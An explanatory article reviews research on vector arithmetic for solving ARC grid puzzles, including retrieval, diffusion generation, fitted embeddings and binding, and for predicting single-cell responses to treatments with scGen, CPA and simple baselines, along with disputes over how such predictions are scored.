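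The results for ARC-1 and ARC-2 are somewhat optimistic because Haim and McNamee selected the layer with the best average retrieval on these two evaluation sets and then reported retrieval on the same queries. They kept that layer for ARC-GEN, so its gains of 17.4 and 21.5 points are less biased estimates. These gains are smaller than those on ARC-1, but the number of candidates also differs, so one can't tell how much of the drop comes from the choice of layer.

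Pixels may do well because an answer often shares many cells with its query, which helps distinguish the answer from unrelated grids. To test for finer differences, Haim and McNamee tested each answer against 99 copies of it with some cells randomly recolored. When at least 5% of the cells differed, the middle layers of DINOv3 beat pixels by 11 to 22 points.

A third test measured the angle between the averaged vector and the true difference for the query. It was 34 to 55 degrees in the trained encoders, depending on the encoder and dataset, and 33 to 56 degrees in the untrained networks. Vectors from different tasks were nearly perpendicular. Without the untrained networks for comparison, these angles would have looked like strong evidence that the encoders had learned the rules.

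Changes in color can produce this alignment without learning. At the higher of the two picture resolutions, the control with only a random first layer returns a weighted sum of the number of cells of each color. If most of the black cells turn blue in every pair in a task, the differences between encoded outputs and inputs all point in a similar direction, regardless of which cells change.

To separate the effect of the cells' arrangement from that of such counts, Haim and McNamee shuffled the cells of the correct answer, which keeps its size and colors. This increased the angle by 15 to 19 degrees in the trained encoders, 5 to 7 degrees in the untrained networks and 3 to 5 degrees for pixels. Training therefore made the vectors more sensitive to spatial structure, although most of the alignment doesn't depend on that structure.

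### From the vector to an exact answer

Retrieval works only if the answer grid already exists. To generate an answer, Haim and McNamee trained a diffusion transformer, a network that turns random noise into a picture in several steps, on data from 166,503 tasks. The transformer received the query's vectors, one for each cell, and the averaged difference as one additional vector. A separately trained decoder converted the results into grids. It rebuilt 99.6% of validation grids exactly, so the reconstruction errors that limited Thoms and colleagues had almost no effect here.

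For each query, the system answered 32 rotated, reflected and recolored versions and combined the answers by vote into two attempts. On 120 ARC-1 evaluation tasks that were not in its training data, 10.8% of its answers were exactly right. A version that received the complete example grids instead of the difference reached 11.3%, which is statistically indistinguishable. That version got more cells right, 77.9% against 70.2%, so the single vector loses some useful detail.

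The change-only score, which gives no credit for copying the query, makes these figures easier to interpret. Copying gets 54.5% of the cells right and so has 45.5% errors. The system with the averaged difference had 29.8% errors, which gives

1 − 29.8 / 45.5 = 0.35

The system thus removed about a third of the errors that copying makes. On ARC-2, it removed only about 6% of copying's errors, getting 59.9% of the cells right compared with 57.2% for copying.

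Two ablations show that the vector controlled the output. When Haim and McNamee set it to zero, 88% of the outputs were exact copies of the query. When they used a vector from another task, the system changed most queries, but usually incorrectly. Its cell accuracy fell to 40.1%, lower than it would have been if the system had just copied the query.

Test-time training raised the share of exact answers to 47.1% on ARC-1, but only to 4.4% on ARC-2. The version with complete example grids reached 34.7% and 1.7%, and used about six times the compute. This accuracy advantage may disappear with more initial training. After twice as much, the two versions reached 49.3% and 46.9% on ARC-1, a difference that could be due to chance.

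Most of the 47.1% score does not depend on having the right vector. The system still solved 41% of the tasks when the vector was missing or wrong throughout the 400 steps of test-time training, evidently because training on the example pairs had stored each task's rule in the weights. The correct vector mainly made this learning faster. After 100 steps, the system solved 33.3% of the tasks with it and 17% to 19% without it. The 10.8% score before test-time training is therefore the better measure of how well a fixed network can solve the tasks using the vector.

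The full system is also large, with about 620 million parameters in the generator alone. ARC Prize lists the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only about 7 million parameters, at roughly 45% on ARC-1 and 8% on ARC-2. The training data and test procedures differ, but a model can reach such scores without a transformation vector.

### Why naming a rule is easier than executing it

The same vectors identified 87.2% of the tasks in one test but produced exact answers to only 10.8% in the other. The tests used different sets of tasks, but there are good reasons to expect a large gap anyway.

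To identify a task, a difference only has to be closer to its own task's average than to the averages of the other 793 tasks. This is easy in a space with 1,024 dimensions, where two unrelated directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.03. A difference can be 50 degrees from its own task's average and still be much closer to it than to any unrelated average.

If two vectors have equal length and the angle between them is θ, their endpoints are 2 sin(θ/2) times that length apart. Assuming equal lengths, at the trained encoders' angles of 34 to 55 degrees, adding the averaged vector to the query's vector would miss the answer's vector by 59% to 92% of the distance between query and answer.

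The two problems also require very different amounts of information. Picking one of 794 tasks takes about 10 bits, but specifying a 10 × 10 grid in ten colors can take up to 332. The query supplies much of the difference, but a solver still has to work out how the rule applies to that grid. For example, the rule "recolor the largest shape" is short to describe, but it changes different cells in each query.

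Haim and McNamee examined this problem by changing single cells and encoding the grids with DINOv3. On otherwise empty grids, moving a cell up and moving it down gave nearly opposite vectors (a cosine similarity of −0.90), and adding the average vector for a move to the average vector for a recoloring predicted the combined change with a similarity of 0.95.

The vectors differed considerably when the grid contained other cells. The next table compares each change on a grid containing five other cells with the same change on an empty grid.

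| Change | Other cells | Cosine similarity to the change on an empty grid |
|---|---|---|
| Move a cell | Same color as the moved cell | 0.24 |
| Recolor a cell | Same color as the cell before or after | 0.53 |
| Add a cell | Same color as the added cell | 0.04 |
| Add a cell | Different color | 0.61 |

Even "add a blue cell here" therefore has no constant vector in this encoder. If the grid already contains blue cells, the correct vector can be almost perpendicular to the one for an empty grid. But when Haim and McNamee measured a move and a recoloring in the same grid, the sum of the two vectors almost exactly matched the vector for the combined change, with a similarity of 0.998. A suitable vector thus exists for each grid, but it has to be computed from that grid. Unlike plain addition, a generator that receives both the query and the averaged difference can do this.

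Transformation vectors also capture position weakly. Haim and McNamee predicted the effect of adding five cells by summing the vectors for adding each one separately. The sum had a similarity of 0.905 to the true change, but using cells in the wrong places still gave 0.887. The vector's overall direction therefore mostly reflects the number and colors of the cells. The vector does contain their positions, since a linear classifier identified which of nine places a new cell occupied with 97.8% accuracy, but they affect its direction so little that a search by distance can easily miss them.

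These single-cell results explain why execution would be hard, but they are exploratory. Haim and McNamee have not yet connected them to ARC tasks.

### Searching for a vector instead of subtracting

Subtraction is a quick way to obtain a task vector, but a better vector may exist. In *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks*, Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026) searched for one by training Vision ARC, a network from *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (2026) that treats each task as translating one image into another. For every training task, the network learned a task embedding, a list of 512 numbers that specifies which rule to apply. The embedding is learned directly rather than computed by an encoder or by subtracting one grid from another.

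For a new task, the original method starts with a random embedding and trains it together with the whole network on the example pairs. Deliège and colleagues found that this embedding often stays close to its random starting point, and that fixing it at zero hardly reduces accuracy. As in Haim and McNamee's ablation, the changing weights can encode the rule without the vector.

They therefore trained the embedding first, with the network fixed, and then the network. To test whether the embeddings described the rules, they fitted new ones to tasks from the original training set. With their method, the task's original embedding was among the five closest to the new one 86% of the time, compared with 6.5% for the original method.

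Fitting only the embedding solved 17.2% of the ARC-1 evaluation tasks within two attempts, and training the network as well raised this to 55.2%. The table below compares this result with those of the systems that subtract.

| Source of the vector | Network fixed | Network trained on the task's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged difference, encoder trained for it (larger network) | 8% | 33% |
| Averaged difference, frozen image encoder | 10.8% | 47.1% |
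| Embedding fitted to the example pairs | 17.2% | 55.2% |

The systems differ in their networks, training data and test procedures, so small differences in their scores mean little. But even with a vector fitted to the task, a network trained to use such vectors solved fewer than one in five tasks. In all three cases, most of the solved tasks required changes to the network. This suggests that execution is a larger obstacle than finding the vector. Trying eight embeddings and keeping the best one raised the score only from 17.2% to 18.5%, and applying two embeddings in sequence raised it to 20.3%.

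A simpler experiment shows that well-ordered vectors can still fail. Deliège and colleagues trained Vision ARC on tasks that move a single cell by up to five places horizontally and vertically, which gives 121 rules. The embeddings formed an almost regular grid that matched the moves. When the training set omitted some moves, fitting a new embedding could usually recover those between known moves but not those outside their range.

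The network also failed to combine steps. It could move a cell one or three places to the right, but Deliège and colleagues found no embedding that moved it four places when training had not included that move. They suspect the cause was the network that executes the embedding, which had never learned to make four-place moves. So even when vectors are arranged regularly, adding them may not produce a rule the network can carry out.

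Other systems train the network to support a search. *Searching Latent Program Spaces* (2024) describes one that learns a space of vectors for rules, then searches it by gradient steps for a vector that fits the example pairs. This search doubled the system's performance on tasks unlike those in its training data.

In *Neural Analogical Reasoning*, Sonwane, Lalwani and colleagues (2022) instead trained a small network for each elementary change, such as shifting shapes to the right or turning them into squares. Each network takes a latent vector and returns another, so the networks can be chained in any order. A search then tries to find a sequence that turns the example input into its output. On 3 × 3 grids of simple shapes, it found a working sequence for 94.7% of pairs generated by programs of up to ten steps, and for all of them when the training data included labels for shape and position.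 This overcomes the problem with combining changes, but the training data had to show each elementary change separately, and the grids were much simpler than those in ARC.

### Binding vectors instead of adding them

A vector symbolic algebra avoids some of the limits of addition by using an operation called binding. Its vectors represent items and their properties according to fixed formulas instead of learned ones. In the version Joffe and Eliasmith use, binding, written ⊛, serves the same purpose as a tensor product but combines two vectors into a third of the same length instead of a larger table. It converts both vectors with a Fourier transform, which re-expresses a list of numbers as a combination of waves, then multiplies them entry by entry and converts the result back.

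They represent positions by vectors φ(p), constructed so that binding adds positions:

φ(p) ⊛ φ(r) = φ(p + r)

A scene is the sum of its items, each bound to its position. Binding the whole scene to φ(r) gives

(item₁ ⊛ φ(p₁) + item₂ ⊛ φ(p₂)) ⊛ φ(r) = item₁ ⊛ φ(p₁ + r) + item₂ ⊛ φ(p₂ + r)

So φ(r) moves every item by the same amount in any scene. Adding a fixed vector could not do this, because the difference between the scenes before and after the move depends on which items they contain and where those items are.

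One can estimate such a vector from an example pair by unbinding, which means binding the output to the inverse of the input. Joffe and Eliasmith describe an earlier program that solved Raven's matrices, a type of visual intelligence test, in this way. It unbound each cell from the next, averaged the resulting transformation vectors, and bound the average to the second-last cell to predict the missing one. This is the same procedure as with subtraction, except that unbinding replaces subtraction and binding replaces addition.

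Binding can also represent cycles. If v multiplies one entry of the Fourier transform by the imaginary unit i, binding to v four times multiplies that entry by i⁴ = 1 and restores the original. But binding can't represent conditional rules, which change some inputs and leave others alone. If x ⊛ v = x for even one vector x that has an inverse, unbinding x from both sides leaves v equal to the identity, so v changes no vector. The order of two bindings also doesn't matter, so a single bound vector can't represent every rule in ARC.

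Joffe and Eliasmith therefore solve each task with a set of if-then rules instead of a single vector. Their solver divides each grid into objects and encodes each object's color, center and shape. It explains the example outputs with a short list of operations, such as moving, recoloring and filling. For each operation, a single-layer network then learns which objects the operation applies to. This gives rules such as "if the object is a short stripe, color it red".

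This works well when the rules are simple. It solved 94.5% of the tasks in Sort-of-ARC, where the solver has to move only the objects with a certain color or shape. But it solved only 3.0% of the ARC-1 evaluation tasks and none of the 120 public ARC-2 evaluation tasks. The ARC-1 score is close to the 2% that Thoms and colleagues got, but this solver had to work out the output size itself. On the 160 ConceptARC tasks that both groups used, the solver got about 17% of the test grids right, compared with about 6% for their averaged vector.

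The solver has no operation for reflecting an object, and it can't apply several operations in sequence to the same object. A system can also easily find a wrong rule that fits the examples. The solver got only 3.0% of the ARC-1 evaluation tasks right, although its rules reproduced every example output for 33.5% of them. A vector that takes each example input to its output may likewise fail on the query, so reproducing the examples is weak evidence that a system has found the intended rule.

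## Predicting how cells respond to a treatment

An approximate answer can be useful in biology, whereas a puzzle grid with one wrong square counts as a failure. Suppose researchers have treated several types of blood cell with a drug and want to know how another type would respond. A rough prediction can help them choose which experiments to run, and the results then show how good the prediction was.

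Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA molecules from each gene in a cell, which indicates how active the gene is. Researchers adjust these counts for the total count and take logarithms, which gives a vector for each cell with one entry for each of several thousand genes. Most entries are zero.

Nobody can measure the same cell before and after a treatment, because sequencing destroys the cell, as *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) points out. The data are therefore a group of treated cells and a group of untreated ones, not example pairs. One can still subtract the untreated group's mean from the treated group's, as with photos of smiling and unsmiling people. But the two means don't show how the response varies between cells. If half the cells respond strongly and half don't respond at all, adding the mean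 difference gives every cell half of the strong response.

### How scGen works

Mohammad Lotfollahi and colleagues introduced scGen, the best-known program of this kind, in 2019. To predict the response of a held-out cell type, it works as follows:

1. Train a variational autoencoder to rebuild the cells' gene activity, leaving out the treated cells of the held-out type.
2. Encode the treated and untreated cells of the other types, and subtract the mean untreated vector from the mean treated vector.
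3. Encode the untreated cells of the held-out type and add the difference to each of them.
4. Decode the results into predicted gene activity.

The current version in pertpy, a software library for analyzing such experiments, uses 100 latent dimensions by default.

The treated and untreated groups should contain the same mix of cell types, just as the smiling and non-smiling faces used to compute a smile vector should include the same mix of men and women.

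The obvious comparison is the mean shift, which does the same arithmetic without an encoder. It adds the average change in the other cell types' gene activity directly to the gene activity of the held-out type's untreated cells.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models*, compared scGen with the mean shift on a standard dataset of 16,893 human immune cells. The cells belong to seven types, and about half of the cells had received interferon-β, a protein that switches on antiviral genes. The researchers held out each type in turn. They scored each method by the R² between the predicted and real mean activity of the 100 genes that responded most, where 1 is a perfect prediction. scGen scored 0.868 and the mean shift 0.810, so the mean shift achieved most of scGen's accuracy on this measure without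 a neural network.

### When cell types respond differently

The mean shift assumes that a treatment changes gene activity by the same amount in every cell type. scGen assumes only that the treatment shifts each cell type's average latent encoding by the same vector. A nonlinear decoder can turn the same latent step into different changes in gene activity. For example, if a gene's activity is the square of a latent number, adding 1 to that number raises the activity from 1 to 4 in one cell and from 4 to 9 in another. But the decoder was not trained on treated cells of the held-out type, so it has to extrapolate from the other cell types.

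Cell types can differ in the size or the direction of their response. Suppose a treatment changes two genes by (4, 2) in one cell type and by (2, 1) in another, so the mean shift, which serves as the prediction for a third type, is (3, 1.5). If the third type's true response is (1, 0.5), the prediction is three times too large, and multiplying it by one third corrects it. If the true response is (1, 3), no multiple of the mean shift is correct. The closest multiple is (2, 1), and its error is 71% as long as the true response.

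In the interferon data, the main problem with the mean shift was its size. Sun and colleagues found that it underestimated the response of monocytes and dendritic cells, which respond strongly, and overestimated that of cell types that respond weakly. Multiplying the shift by the best possible number for each cell type raised the score from 0.810 to 0.877. Finding that number requires knowing the true response, but estimating it from how active the relevant genes were before treatment gave 0.872. A single multiplier per cell type was therefore enough to match scGen on this measure.

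They then adjusted the direction by giving more weight to the responses of cell types whose untreated cells resembled those of the held-out type. The next table compares the result with scGen's on the same measure.

| Treatment | Held out | scGen | Weighted and rescaled shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interferon-β | Immune cell type | 0.868 | 0.924 |
| *Salmonella* infection | Gut cell type | 0.742 | 0.887 |
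| Parasitic worm infection | Gut cell type | 0.846 | 0.888 |
| Bacterial toxin | Species | 0.409 | 0.576 |

Sun and colleagues developed the corrections on the interferon data, so the other three rows are better evidence, and the method did best there too. It still assumes that a treatment increases or decreases existing activity. Sun and colleagues expect it to fail if the treatment changes cells into a different type.

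### Separate vectors for drug, dose and cell type

scGen computes one vector for one treatment. Its successor CPA, which Lotfollahi, Klimovskaia Susmelj and colleagues (2023) describe in *Predicting cellular responses to complex perturbations in high‐throughput screens*, can handle many drugs at different doses. It represents a cell of type t that received two drugs as

z = b + s₁(dose₁) v₁ + s₂(dose₂) v₂ + uₜ

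Here v₁ and v₂ are the vectors for the drugs, uₜ is the vector for the cell type, and s₁ and s₂ are learned curves that convert each dose into a step size. The remaining part, b, is the cell's basal state. During training, a second network learns to predict the treatment and cell type from b, and the encoder learns to remove the information that makes this possible. A decoder turns z into gene activity. One can predict how a cell would have responded to a different drug by replacing the drug vector and decoding again.

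CPA learns its drug vectors instead of computing them by subtraction, but it keeps scGen's main assumption, that a treatment shifts the encoding by the same vector in every cell type. Removing a drug from CPA's formula changes z by s(dose) v, so only the decoder can make the response depend on cell type.

Lotfollahi and colleagues tested CPA on lung cancer cells treated with four drugs, leaving out the second-highest dose of each. Its predicted dose curves agreed well with the measurements. They also used it to predict how cells would respond to 5,329 unmeasured combinations of genetic changes, 97.6% of all possible combinations in the experiment. They warn that predictions can be spurious for a treatment that is entirely absent from the training data, both alone and in combination.

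CPA does much worse when there is only one treatment. Lotfollahi and colleagues reported that it captured responses specific to individual cell types in the interferon data. But when Sun and colleagues tested it on four datasets, the changes it predicted had a correlation of about zero with the real ones. Sun and colleagues used the default settings and note that CPA was designed for experiments with many drugs or doses, so their results don't show that it fails at its intended task.

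Other successors, such as scPRAM and scVIDR, use optimal transport, which matches two groups of cells so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. The matched cells stand in for the missing example pairs, though they may not correspond biologically. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, scPRAM did at least as well as scGen on all nine measures for interferon and the bacterial toxin, but on only three for *Salmonella* and none for the worm infection.

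### Benchmarks on new cell types

scGen has done well in independent tests against similar programs. In *scArchon*, Radig, Droit and colleagues (2026) compared nine programs on six datasets, holding out one cell type, patient or species at a time. The program trVAE ranked first overall, and scGen, scPRAM and scVIDR were consistently near the top. By general error measures, though, almost half the programs did no better than the mean shift.

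A good overall score can also hide biological errors. Radig and colleagues checked which functions, such as virus defense, were unusually common among the genes with the largest changes. For one type of T cell, the real response to interferon involved 72 such functions. scGen predicted 252, of which 41 were correct. A biologist who relied on the prediction would have investigated many responses that did not occur.

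Prediction was harder when the treatment was not the main source of variation. In data from five brain cancer patients, the cells predicted for a new patient tended to resemble untreated ones, probably because differences between patients masked the effect of the drug.

Li and colleagues tested six programs, including scGen, on new cell types and found that none transferred responses consistently. Similarity between untreated cells did not reliably predict how well responses would transfer. Transfer was poor in one set of immune cells with similar starting states, but good between species whose cells differed considerably, because those cells responded similarly to a bacterial toxin.

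Radig and colleagues were much less positive about the same species data. The predicted cells did not overlap meaningfully with the real ones, and the mean shift was among the best methods by squared error. The choice of measure may explain the disagreement. Li and colleagues compared, among other things, whole activity profiles, much of which are unchanged by treatment.

The mean shift also works well for some genetic changes. *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026) describes a test in which models learned the effects of disrupting individual genes in three human cell lines and predicted them in a fourth. Averaging each gene's effect over the first three lines gave the highest correlation with the real changes, at least 0.7 for 59% of the genes. The best deep model's correlation averaged 0.460.

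### Predicting a treatment that nobody has tested

If a treatment is new, there is no measured difference to transfer, so the model has to infer its effect from other treatments or from knowledge about genes. New treatments therefore need a different baseline from treatments already measured in other cell lines, and *OCCAM* (2026) includes both. The baseline for a previously measured treatment adds its effect from other cell lines, while the baseline for a new treatment adds the average effect of all treatments in the training data.

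Most tests of the second problem use gene perturbations, which switch genes on or off or otherwise change their activity. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five foundation models (large networks trained on data from many cells) and two other deep models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*.

Their first test was an intermediate case, in which the individual perturbations were known but their combination was new. The data came from an experiment that increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time and of 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single perturbations and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The baseline simply added the two individual effects:

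predicted activity = y(A) + y(B) − y(untreated)

This baseline applies the parallelogram rule to the logarithms of gene activity, without an encoder. If A doubles a gene's activity and B triples it, the baseline predicts that together they will multiply it by six.

Every deep model had a substantially larger error than this sum, although the baseline used no data on pairs. One reason is that most effects roughly add up. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues measured 1,000 genes for each of the 124 pairs and found clear departures from the sum in only 5,035 of 124,000 cases, or 4%.

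A more complex model could be most useful for those exceptions. To see whether the models could find them, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues looked at where each model's prediction differed most from the sum. No model did better than a baseline that always predicts no change. The models mostly predicted effects smaller than the sum and rarely identified pairs of genes that reinforced each other.

The second test involved single genes that the models had not seen perturbed. None of the deep models consistently beat the average activity across the training perturbations, or a linear model of the form

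predicted activity = G W p + m

where p is a short vector for the perturbed gene, G contains a vector for each measured gene, W is a fitted matrix and m is the average across the training perturbations. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also report a simple baseline that outperformed leading deep models.

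The linear model consistently beat everything else when it took p from an experiment that had perturbed genes in another cell line. This suggests that data on perturbations are more useful than data on ordinary cells, since training on ordinary cells helped very little. It doesn't show that the effects of untested perturbations are predictable, because using p from another cell line makes the task much closer to transferring a known treatment to new cells.

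Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues acknowledge that they used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, and did not remove perturbations that may have failed to affect their target gene.

### Disputes about how to score predictions

Averages can score well because many perturbations have the same side effects. Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*, found that in one cell line, 46% of perturbed cells were in the phase before a cell copies its DNA, compared with 25% of untreated cells. Many perturbations damage chromosomes, which can stop the cells from dividing. A model can predict this shared change without using any information about the perturbed gene.

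Suppose that perturbing a typical gene changes the activity of two other genes by (5, 5), while perturbing one particular gene changes their activity by (6, 4). Predicting (5, 5) for that gene gives a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true change. Measured from the average perturbed cell instead of an untreated cell, the true change is (1, −1) and the prediction is (0, 0), so the prediction no longer looks accurate.

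Across ten datasets, Viñas Torné and colleagues found that the average of all perturbed cells predicted changes relative to untreated cells better than CPA and two other deep models, GEARS and scGPT. When they scored only the 20 genes that changed most, scGPT did best on data from one of the six sources. When they used the corrected reference point, some methods could partly recover the effects of perturbing groups of genes with related functions. *scDFM* (2026), which introduces a newer model, also reports scores with this correction.

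Li and colleagues found a similar problem with scores based on total gene activity. The correlation between predicted and real activity was above 0.95 on most datasets and tended to be highest for weak perturbations, where predicting no change is almost correct. When they scored the changes instead, models did better on strong perturbations.

Their results also provide the best argument for deep models. On unseen genes, a deep model called PerturbNet identified an average of 56% of the 100 genes with the clearest changes, while most other methods did badly on several datasets. To identify such genes, a model must predict both the average gene activity and how much it varies between cells. Adding the same shift to every cell leaves the predicted variation unchanged, even if the treatment alters the real variation.

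No method that Sun and colleagues tested produced realistic individual cells. A classifier could tell predicted cells from real ones almost perfectly. It could do the same for random vectors with the correct means and correlations, because 95% of the entries in the real data are exactly zero.

The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that the value of foundation models is still unsettled, since they do better on some measures in some recent benchmarks. It recommends choosing measures to suit the intended use. For new cell types, Li and colleagues also propose experiments that include similar cells with different responses and dissimilar cells with the same response, so that a model can't succeed just by matching cells that look alike.
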